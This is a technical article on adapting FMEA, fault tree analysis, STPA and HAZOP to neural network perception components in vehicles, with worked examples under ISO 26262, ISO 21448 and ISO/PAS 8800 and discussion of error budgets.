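# FMEA, fault tree and cause-effect analysis of neural network components in vehicles

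## How FMEA and fault trees work, and what a trained network lacks

In vehicle engineering, safety analysis is a structured search for the ways a car part can contribute to a hazard and their causes. Carmakers have long used two methods for it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from each way a part can fail to the effects on the road. Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Barsalou (2022) recounts in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that FMEA dates back to a 1949 US military standard and that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

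FMEA and fault tree analysis were developed for parts that break. Many driving functions now depend on learned components, which are software elements, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component can produce a dangerous output even when every wire, chip and line of code works as designed. The running example is a camera network, a neural network that takes in images from a forward-facing camera and must report any pedestrian ahead so that the car can brake.

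Three ISO documents each cover part of the safety of neural network components in vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, weaknesses in specification or performance that can lead to a hazard even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI elements in road vehicles and adapts the other two documents to them.

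### FMEA, column by column

An FMEA is a table that a team of engineers fills in row by row. Most of the industry now works from a 2019 handbook published by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German carmakers' association, the VDA. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the VDA's quality centre, VDA QMC, lists seven steps: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. A failure mode is the way an element fails to deliver what its users require of it, so the team has to write down the element's function before it can write down a failure.

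A brake pressure sensor measures the hydraulic pressure in the brake system and sends the value to a control module. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, analysed such a system for the US road safety regulator and found two failure modes for this sensor and 19 faults that could cause them. They gave no scores for occurrence or detection because they worked at the concept stage and had no actual design to score. The entries in the row below are therefore invented for illustration.

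| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Brake pressure sensor: measures the pressure and sends the value to the control module |
| Failure mode | The reading is higher than the true pressure |
| Effect | The module adds too little pressure, and the car brakes less than it should |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Cause | Moisture in the connector shifts the signal |
| Prevention control | Sealed connector of a type with a good record |
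| Occurrence (O) | 4 |
| Detection control | Climate-chamber test before release |
| Detection (D) | 3 |

Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity rates the effect of a failure, and a 10 means that the failure may endanger a person without warning. Occurrence rates how often the cause arises, given the prevention control. Detection rates how well engineers catch problems before the car reaches the customer, and a high score means poor detection. It does not cover detection by the car while driving, which the 2019 handbook treats in a separate chapter. AIAG (2019) announced that chapter as a supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response.

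Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on which part of the chain the analyst is examining. In a row for the control module, "pressure reading too high" would move to the cause column. The form also works for manufacturing, with a production step in each row instead of a part. Engineers call this a process FMEA, and one company has applied it to the training of networks.

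A large FMEA can have hundreds of rows, and no team can act on all of them. The traditional way to rank them is the risk priority number, the product of the three scores:

RPN = S × O × D = 10 × 4 × 3 = 120

The risk priority number can range from 1 to 1,000. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) argues that the scores should not be multiplied because they are only ranks. They put categories in order, but multiplication also needs equal intervals and a true zero. Nothing makes the distance from severity 3 to 4 equal to the distance from 9 to 10, and the scales have no true zero. One symptom is that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 distinct products, some of which are shared by as many as 24 combinations. At a value of 360, a hazardous failure that strikes one vehicle in three without warning, and that engineers have a fair chance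 of catching at the design stage, ties with an equally common flaw in fit and finish that no design check can catch. Similarly, a faint rattle that customers hardly notice, scored 2 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 10 for detection, gets the same value as the sensor row, 120.

In practice, the old method already required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores, according to Quality Digest (2020). Wheeler's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the ranking of less severe failure modes, which had no such rule. He still thought FMEA was worth doing at the design stage, before there was any data, as long as nobody multiplied the scores.

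The 2019 handbook replaced the product of the three scores with action priority. The team looks up the scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and finds a priority of High, Medium or Low. For High, the team must either improve something or write down a strong reason why the current controls suffice. For Medium, it should do one or the other, and for Low, both are optional. In the matrix Barsalou reproduces, the pressure sensor is rated High and the rattle Low. SAE International (2021) has since added action priority to its own FMEA standard, J1739, as an alternative to the product.

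Action priority fixes the arithmetic, but its inputs are still a team's judgement, and a small change in one score can change the priority sharply. If a better seal lowers the sensor's occurrence score from 4 to 3, the risk priority number falls from 120 to 90, but the action priority drops from High to Low, skipping Medium. Barsalou also tested whether the new scheme saves work by generating 10,000 random combinations of scores. He found that 3,199 were rated High, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100. When he included those rated Medium, the total rose to just over 5,250 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test compared workload using random scores rather than real FMEAs, with a conventional threshold of 100 that Barsalou advises against in practice, and it did not measure whether the cars are safer.

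FMEA has another limit that no scoring scheme fixes. Each row follows one failure, so the analysis tends to miss events that do harm only when they happen together.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree represents combinations of failures directly. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and asks what could cause it, then asks the same of each answer until the branches end in basic events that need no further explanation. Gates connect each event to its possible causes below. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur for the event to occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

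Suppose a car has two brake pressure sensors, A and B, and the control module can manage with either. Both draw their power from one supply, C. The top event T is that the module receives no pressure reading:

T = (A fails AND B fails) OR C fails

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any of those events were removed. This tree has two, {A, B} and {C}. The set {A, B, C} would also cause the top event, but it is not minimal because C alone is enough. Cut sets are useful even before any failure probabilities are known. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so {C} shows that a power supply failure can still cause the top event on its own, despite the second sensor.

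With failure rates the tree also gives a probability. Say that each sensor fails at a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the supply at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (both rates are invented), and that the car drives 500 hours a year. The probability that a part with rate λ fails within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when the product is small. That makes 0.001 for each sensor and 0.00001 for the supply. The AND gate multiplies:

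P(A and B) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

The OR gate adds, less a negligible overlap:

P(T) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is about one car in 91,000 each year. The supply causes ten elevenths of these failures, so a third sensor would not be worth the cost.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the basic events are independent, meaning that the failure of A does not change the probability that B fails. If one sensor failure in twenty comes from moisture that gets into both connectors at once, this shared cause alone contributes 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the figure for an independent pair, and the probability of the top event rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, built fault trees for two real industrial systems with redundant channels. Their modelling method lets an analyst copy the subtree of one channel to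 represent the other, but they warn against doing so without a precise analysis of common causes. Duplicating the camera network would be the extreme case, because two identical networks make the same mistake on the same image.

A fault tree for software still shows the structure of a failure, meaning its paths and cut sets, but mostly can't be used to calculate probabilities. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) allows basic events such as a wrong requirement, a logic error, a timing problem or a human configuration error, but finds no statistically sound failure probabilities for them.

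System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions and the conditions behind them, rather than for broken parts. The analysts name the losses and hazards they want to avoid, draw the system as control loops of commands and feedback, and examine each command in turn. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong moment, or given for the wrong length of time or with the wrong strength. For each such case, the analysts search the loop for causes and write a requirement to prevent it. Becker and colleagues list, for example, a brake control module that does not raise the pressure although another vehicle system has requested braking. On their brake system, STPA yielded 159 unsafe control actions and 722 causal factors, while the FMEA yielded 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults. The units differ, so the totals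 do not show which method finds more.

### Two chains from cause to harm

FMEA and fault trees rely on a model of how things go wrong, which engineers usually take from a 2004 paper on dependable computing by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the underlying cause, such as moisture in a connector. It may produce an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, here the false pressure in the module's memory. If the error reaches the outside, the result is a failure, meaning that the system no longer delivers the service it should. The chain repeats from level to level, since the sensor's failure is a fault for the brake system. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens presentation by Zeller, presents this chain alongside a second one, from ISO 21448, in which nothing has to be faulty in that sense.

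The second chain begins with a functional insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, distinguish specification insufficiencies, such as a detection range too short for the roads the car will use, from performance insufficiencies, such as a detector that finds too few obstacles. Either kind can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, a circumstance in the driving scene, causes it to produce a wrong output.

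For the camera network, the chain might start with training images that contain few people under umbrellas at dusk, which leaves the network poor at recognising them (the insufficiency). Someone with an umbrella then steps into the road at dusk (the triggering condition). The network fails to detect the person (a false negative), and the car does not brake. ISO 21448 calls this failure to brake hazardous behaviour. Harm still depends on the scene and the people in it, because the driver may brake or the pedestrian may jump back.

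Missing a pedestrian in a single frame seldom leads to a collision. If the network detects the pedestrian in the next frame, the car can make up for the delay by braking harder. Czarnecki and Kuwajima base their method on this observation.

In practice, the chains differ in how they begin. Moisture affects one connector in one car, and a mechanic can replace that connector, whereas an insufficiency is present from the first day in every car that runs the same network, with no defective part to find. ISO 21448 requires companies to identify such insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, though, it suggests analysing the system's architecture to find them but provides no concrete method. VDA similarly objects that SOTIF work yields no specific countermeasures and needs to be supplemented by a procedure such as FMEA. Engineers therefore return to the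 older methods and have to ask whether these still suit a neural network.

### What the classical methods take for granted

FMEA and fault trees rely on a full specification of correct output, parts with separate functions, a list of known failure modes, and stable failure rates. A trained network provides none of these, unlike a brake sensor, so a team runs into problems as soon as it starts an FMEA row for a camera's neural network.

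The function column must state the correct output. For the pressure sensor, this is a tolerance around the true pressure. For the network, "reports every pedestrian" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether to count a child whose head alone shows above a parked car, a man sitting on the kerb, or a life-size figure on a poster. The developers never wrote these rules down. They supplied labelled images instead, which Zeller calls "specification by example". An engineer can use the label to mark an output right or wrong, but the images the network receives on the road have no labels. VDA describes this as a limit of FMEA for all software, since the analysis doesn't cover risks from states that nobody specified or modelled. For a learned component, most of the input space is unspecified in this way.

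FMEA divides a system into elements and gives each a function, and a fault tree ends in events that belong to distinct parts. A brake system can be divided this way because the sensor measures and the modulator adjusts the pressure. In a neural network, a very large number of numerical weights contribute jointly to each output, and engineers cannot reliably identify which group of them recognises legs. Zeller lists this difficulty of dividing a network into blocks that a human can understand among the reasons why assurance is hard. If the network is one indivisible part, an analyst filling in the cause column has to look outside it, in the training data, the training process or the driving scene.

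An engineer can write a failure mode for a pedestrian detector by negating its function, as in "does not report a pedestrian". That entry is correct, but it applies to every pedestrian detector and gives a designer little to work on. Engineers can be more specific about electronic parts because they know in advance that a circuit can short or break. According to VDA, the quantitative relative of FMEA that they use for electronics even requires a database of failure modes as an input. No comparable catalogue exists for what a particular network does wrong. A team may learn from tests that its network misses people under umbrellas, but it cannot know how many similar failure modes it has yet to find.

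That leaves the rates. The calculation with two sensors worked because a sensor's failure rate stays roughly constant as long as the car operates within its design limits. A network's miss rate depends on what it is looking at. Suppose the camera network misses 1 in 100 pedestrians by day and 20 in 100 on wet nights (invented figures again). A car that meets 5% of its pedestrians on wet nights and the rest by day has an overall miss rate of

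0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195

For a car that meets 40% of them on wet nights, the same sum gives 0.086, more than four times as much, even though the network is identical. Retraining would change all of these numbers. Zeller reports that his group did not yet have a way to assign probabilities to such weaknesses. Conventional software also lacks dependable failure rates, so this problem is not unique to networks, but a conventional program at least has written requirements, and modules that can fill the rows of an FMEA table.

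The independence assumption is also hard to justify, because ten successive frames show the same person in the same coat and the same rain. If an analyst treated the frames as independent, the chance of missing that person in all ten on a wet night would be 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If the 20 in 100 people missed are instead those whose appearance the network cannot handle at all, the chance is close to one in five.

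## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a safety analysis

Since December 2024, carmakers have had official guidance for components that lack a full specification, separable parts and stable failure rates. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product or the process. The document therefore focuses on how a company can build an assurance argument, a structured case that a particular system is safe enough. Safety analysis supplies some of the evidence for that argument.

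ISO sells the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs, although PAS stands for "publicly available specification". The free preview ends after the introduction, so the only public information about the clauses is their headings in the table of contents and the individual passages that papers quote or paraphrase.

ISO describes its safety analysis approach as "focused on insufficiencies". ISO 26262 still covers faults such as a corrupted memory cell, though with some adaptation. It also covers ordinary code inside an AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, gives the example of a pre-processing component without AI. ISO also leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083, which deals with automated driving. A team analysing the camera network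 therefore starts from hazards and safety requirements that others have worked out.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the car's surroundings. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is more general and applies to any industry. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

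### From triggering condition to AI error

Clause 6.7 contains the model on which the analysis is based. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes its central chain, in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an "AI error". One component's error can then propagate through the AI system. This merges the separate chains of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by putting faults and insufficiencies in the same place. In the camera example, the false negative is the AI error. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame may compensate for the missed detection. If it doesn't, the error leaves the AI system and the car fails to brake.

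Clause 6.7.2 sorts root causes into classes, and clause 6.7.3 sorts errors by their impact on safety. The preview gives only these headings. ISO's public abstract names three sources of undesired behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists a duty to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors", which suggests that one impact class holds the errors that can contribute to a hazard. An analyst needs some such division because a perception network makes many errors that do not affect safety. For example, missing a pedestrian behind a fence on the far pavement has no effect on braking.

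### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives a fuller account of the same idea and is free to read. It proposed that the standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800, refer to a causal model of how learned components fail. The published ISO/PAS 8800 contains such a model, and its causal chain follows a similar outline.

Burton adapts the chain of fault, error and failure in the 2004 paper by Avizienis and colleagues to a trained network. Limits in the training data or the network's architecture leave the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose this insufficiency, and the model produces a wrong output. Post-processing may still catch the error, for example by suppressing outputs for unfamiliar images, repeating the calculation by another route or checking whether the result is plausible.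 Burton counts this as a safety-related failure only if the error can lead to an unsafe action and post-processing does not compensate for it enough.

To recognise a failure, engineers need some statement of correct behaviour. Burton accepts that nobody can specify the right output for every image and writes a contract instead:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the car and its surroundings, M(i) for the output of the whole learned system, and G for the guarantee the output must meet. For a pedestrian detector, the guarantee is that in any sequence of N images, the system correctly detects each pedestrian within the critical range often enough and precisely enough to avoid a collision. Engineers still have to set values for the range, N and the tolerances. The guarantee can then go in the function column of an FMEA, replacing "reports every pedestrian",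 which was too vague.

No test can prove the contract for all images, so Burton turns it into a probability. Among the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often they occur on the road, the share that also satisfies G must reach an acceptance criterion, AC. In practice the engineers count:

λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (test inputs that satisfy A), with 1 − λ > AC

This count gives every test input the same weight, which can mislead badly. With the invented miss rates used earlier, 1% by day and 20% on wet nights, a test set with equal numbers of both gives λ = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.105, but the car that meets only 5% of its pedestrians on wet nights misses 0.0195 of them. Burton advises choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution, and concedes that any measured rate will only approximate the rate on the road because nobody can fully describe that distribution.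 Safety analysis can help engineers understand what causes the errors and where they cluster, which gives them better grounds for trusting the estimate.

Burton places two kinds of analysis on the model. The forward one resembles an FMEA. It takes each type of insufficiency, looks for its causes and for the safety goal it could violate, and then lists measures during design and during operation. These are four of the rows for a pedestrian detector, shortened:

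| Error class | Insufficiency | Cause | Design measure | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Unreliable confidence values | Overconfidence, for lack of calibration | Temperature scaling, which recalibrates the values | None |
| False negative | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Adversarial training, on deliberately disturbed images | Robustness certificates |
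| False negative | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False positive | Lack of generalisation | Road conditions drift away from the training data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. Instead, Burton assigns metrics to the measures, such as diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that a check catches. Burton also uses "failure mode" for the insufficiency, whereas a brake engineer would use it for the missed pedestrian, which the table lists as an error class. Burton's usage moves the analysis one step closer to causes in data and training, but the causes it finds there are still general. "Lack of generalisation", with a balanced training set as the remedy, would fit almost any detector. Burton offers the table as an illustration, without a trial on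 a real network.

The backward analysis starts from a particular failure found in validation. Suppose a test car fails to brake for the person with the umbrella. The engineers would ask why tracking did not compensate for the missed detection, which similar images the network also misses, and how many people with umbrellas at dusk the training set contains. They can use answers this specific to decide which images to collect. Burton expects teams to need both directions of analysis, and adds that the remedies interact. Filters can remove many false positives while the car drives, but some errors, such as false negatives, may have no effective remedy at that stage. The designers can then tune the network to produce fewer false negatives and accept more false positives for the filters to remove.

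### Clause 13 and its list of techniques

Clause 13, on the safety analysis of AI systems, is about six pages long. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, it requires the analyst to identify the AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies in the chain of clause 6.7. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm summarise the clause's aims as finding faults and errors that could violate a safety requirement, analysing their causes, and supporting measures against them. Those measures can change the network's design, the dataset, the tests or the requirements.

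Hawkins reports that, in the design phase, the team must also analyse the outputs of the AI system and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements, to determine whether the system can meet its safety requirements. The qualifier allows for networks that cannot be divided into parts with separate functions. A team can nearly always separate image preparation, detection and tracking, but may be unable to divide the system further. ISO/PAS 8800 does include an annex on identifying software units within neural networks, so the committee evidently thought that some division inside a network was possible. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a guide from a vendor of analysis software, more simply treats the learned component as a black box in an FMEA, fault tree or STPA. A team can use such an analysis to list wrong outputs and their effects, but must find the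 causes elsewhere, such as in the separate dataset safety analysis in clause 11.4.3.

Clause 13.4.2 covers safety analysis based on test results, much like Burton's backward direction. This changes the usual timing of an FMEA, because engineers can write general rows early but will find most of a network's particular weaknesses only once they have a trained model to test.

Clause 13.4.3 names the techniques. Abbaspour and colleagues and Ansys give the same six:

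- FMEA
- fault tree analysis
- STPA
- event tree analysis, which works forward from an initial event through the success or failure of each safeguard
- HAZOP, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" to each function
- Bayesian networks, graphs of variables with a probability table for each

Ansys describes the list as open, so a team can apparently comply without an FMEA or a fault tree.

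Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that the required chain from a triggering condition to an error limits which tools for explaining a network can supply the evidence. SHAP, a popular tool, ranks input features by their contribution to an output. Even an accurate ranking can't represent such a chain, because it doesn't show what causes what. They derived 19 criteria from four safety documents and scored six kinds of explanation method. For hazard identification, structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from cause to effect, got 8 of 8 points, and the best method without a causal model got 3. The result depends on their reading of "causal" as "what would change if somebody intervened". They acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria more neutral between methods.

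Their own trial shows that an analysis can have the correct format and still give wrong answers. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including fog, motion blur and extra brightness, and measured how a driving model's planned path changed. A plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed effects from all seven. The fitted causal graph connected only three of them to the path, so an analyst who treated it as a finished cause-and-effect analysis would have left out fog and rain. When they tried to infer the cause of a deviation from signals further down the chain, they were right about 30% of the time, no better than always naming the most common cause.

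The standard's worked safety analysis, in Annex E, uses STPA. The August 2024 draft follows the method's usual steps, from the control structure to the safety measures. STPA is attractive here because analysts can start with a problem in a command, such as a braking request that is never sent, and treat a false negative as one possible cause. They do not need failure rates or an inventory of the network's internal parts. The committee may have found STPA the easiest of the six methods to demonstrate on a learned component, although the annex is informative, not mandatory. Readers who want to see an FMEA row or a fault tree for a neural network have to look to papers from companies and researchers.

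### The stop-sign detector

In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example by Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York. It follows a camera-based stop-sign detector through one cycle of ISO/PAS 8800. The detector prepares each image, draws boxes around objects and assigns each box a type of sign. It sends the results to a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to work out what the car should do.

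The detector has three safety requirements. It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. When there is no stop sign, the probability that it does not report one must be above 99% per frame. It must also place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins derives such numbers from an analysis of the vehicle, which sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car is likely to pass over that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The per-frame figure then follows from that chance, the frame rate, the decision logic and the braking distance. Hawkins does not give the permissible number of misses or any of the arithmetic, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is strict enough.

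At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at an assumed rate of 30 frames per second. The requirement allows the detector to miss the sign in eight of them. If the misses are scattered, the decision component can still use the many other frames. But a detector that recognises nineteen signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame, perhaps because of graffiti, is also correct in 95% of frames, and a car that relied on it would drive through one stop sign in twenty. The requirement allows this because it is measured per frame, whereas the safety target concerns signs. A limit on successive errors, which Burton includes among the possible guarantees, would rule this detector out. The requirement on false detections also depends on the decision component, since errors in 1% of frames at that rate would produce 18 false stop signs a minute.

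Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one score for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common benchmark metric reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. Burton warns that benchmark scores like this are poorly suited to safety, because a missed object can be far more dangerous than a false alarm. Hawkins accepts that the developer must show that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, but does not show it. The network must also reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.

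The example contains no FMEA, fault tree or STPA of the detector, even though Hawkins lists the duty to analyse it. The example still fits Burton's chain. Too few of the about 52,000 images from German roads showed heavy rain (the cause), which could leave the network poor at recognising signs in such weather (the insufficiency). A downpour is then the triggering condition, and a missed sign is the error. The error becomes a failure if the object database has no other source for the sign. In Hawkins, the developers add synthetic images to fill the gap before training. This reasoning is forward analysis, from a known weakness in the data to its possible effect.

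The backward analysis can start from the test results. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached half of its full scale. For denser haze, the developers can add data, change the design, or tell the vehicle team that the car should operate only up to a certain fog density. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report any part of the input space where the system misses its requirements, so there is a formal process for at least the last option.

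### A cause tree under ISO 21448

Work under ISO 21448 uses similar methods from the vehicle level downward. Abbaspour and colleagues mention STPA and apply a cause tree analysis, which starts from an accident and branches into causes, like a fault tree. They analyse a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, the car is on a similar road right beside a motorway, and the perception system mistakenly places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

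Under ISO 26262, this hazard received the lowest rating, QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the analysts gave the same scores for severity and controllability, and had to assess the remaining risk because both were above zero. Their cause tree led from the collision down to a latent learning problem. Its ends correspond to triggering events and driving situations, rather than to broken parts as in a classical fault tree, and the team can set a test target for each. This makes the search for insufficiencies partly concrete, whereas Czarnecki and Kuwajima found no concrete method for it in ISO 21448. However, this is one constructed example, and the analysts assumed that the risk was too high instead of estimating it.

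### Who sets the error budget?

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown, they write, but is vague about how to do it. When a driver supervises the system, a company can test a target for the whole car, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours. At Level 3 and above, safety depends much more on perception.

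Their own approach calculates upward from the components. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each observe 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the person. Allowing for the small sample, the authors estimate the miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

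Supporting the same figure by black-box testing of the finished car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find how often each sensor may miss a pedestrian. If the vehicle team can tolerate a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the sensors are equally good, each may miss a fraction of about √(1.1 × 10⁻⁵ / 3) ≈ 0.0019, or one pedestrian in 520. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues make that assumption for a first analysis because the three sensors work on different physical principles. Heavy rain could still degrade more than one of them at once, and their full framework has a separate step for dependent performance.

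ISO would presumably answer the complaint by pointing to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, which assigns vehicle-level risk to other standards. That explains the gap but doesn't close it, because Werling and colleagues find the same gap in those standards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima partly close it under ISO 21448. They start from an upper limit on the probability of a collision caused by unsafe behaviour and would divide it into limits for different kinds of situation before turning to the components.

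Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which the team gives each requirement a measurable value, tests the system, and compares the estimated risk with a vehicle target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. The loop can correct a bad first guess, but it requires a lot of testing. If the evidence came only from driving, a fleet would need to cover about 3 million kilometres without an event to support that target with 95% confidence, and would have to start again after each substantial change. Simulation can replace some of this driving if the team can show that it matches the road.

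Their sample requirements show how limits can conflict when no one derives them from a vehicle-level risk. The module that decides whether the car is on a suitable road must be right at least 99% of the time, and wrong no more than once in ten hours. If it classifies five times a second, the rate they set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The second limit permits only one, unless it counts whole episodes of misclassification rather than individual errors. They present the list as a proof of concept, so the mismatch matters more as a general warning than as a flaw in their system.

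### The revision under way in 2026

ISO now lists the 2024 specification as due for revision. It first considered a second part in the same format, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), but abandoned that proposal on 16 March 2026. On 7 October it registered two parts of a full international standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will hold the definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for machine learning. Both scopes refer to the risk from "AI errors" instead of the three sources in the 2024 abstract.

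The same working group is preparing two technical reports, both begun on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) could supply the worked analyses that the BSI example lacks, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) might address error budgets. DIN, the German standards body, has so far published only their titles and project details.

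## Listing the failure modes of a perception network

ISO/PAS 8800 lets a team choose FMEA or HAZOP for a learned component, but the team has to list the failure modes itself. Nobody can identify them from a network's weights, so the published schemes for perception define a failure mode as a way in which the network's output differs from the actual road.

FMEA can list a perception network's failure modes without examining its weights, because the method has always defined failure by what the users of an element require. The user of the camera network is the software that decides whether to brake, and that software receives only the network's output.

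### Guidewords for the car's picture of the road

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) divide a driving system into four elements that sense, understand, decide and act. They look for failures at the interface between understanding and deciding, where the system passes on a "world model", its current estimate of the lanes, vehicles and people around the car. The deciding software has to treat this model as true because it has nothing else to check it against. They call a significant difference between the model and the real road a hazardous internal system state. They specify "significant" because every such model lags slightly behind events and has limited resolution.

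To find these differences, Molloy and McDermid adapt HAZOP, whose guidewords chemical engineers devised for flows through pipes. They think STPA is useful for the whole vehicle, but that a method based on flows suits a system that processes information. A 1990s version of HAZOP for software used fewer guidewords because it assumed simple data, such as single values. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid returned to the original eleven.

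They dropped "before" and "after" because it matters which objects are in the model, not the order in which they were added. "Reverse" now means a wrong sign, as when the network reports that a pedestrian walking towards the car is walking away from it. They also added "intermittent", for an object that the network finds, loses and finds again.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, best illustrates "late" and "intermittent" failures. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. In the preceding seconds it had repeatedly changed its classification of her, discarding the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. Changes of label would have done less harm in a system that kept that record, so Molloy and McDermid insist that an analyst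 must know the design around the network.

Many deviations are harmless. In one example, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry, which would vanish from the screen as the car drove on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could be dangerous if the car slowed down and the driver behind did not expect it.

Five of the ten guidewords overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all describe objects that the network fails to report, while "more" and "as well as" describe reported objects that don't exist. Molloy and McDermid concede that experience may reduce these five to false negatives and false positives. The other five ("other than", "reverse", "early", "late" and "intermittent") contribute more to the analysis, because a team that counts only misses and false alarms could easily overlook the failures they describe.

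### The York analysis of a lane-keeping car

The partial analysis covers a car that keeps its lane and its distance. The analysts describe a scenario, including the type of road and what counts as success, and list the information the function needs. They then apply the guidewords to each piece of information and record the deviation, hazard, consequences and possible causes. From these they derive safety requirements.

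Lane centring by camera needs six pieces of information, including the lane markings and the curvature of the road ahead. Combining "less" with lane markings gives a deviation in which the network detects fewer markings than there are. The car may then follow a path that does not match its lane. On a motorway it could drift across lanes of traffic going the same way, but on an ordinary main road it could meet oncoming cars. The full table has 26 deviations, each considered on three types of road.

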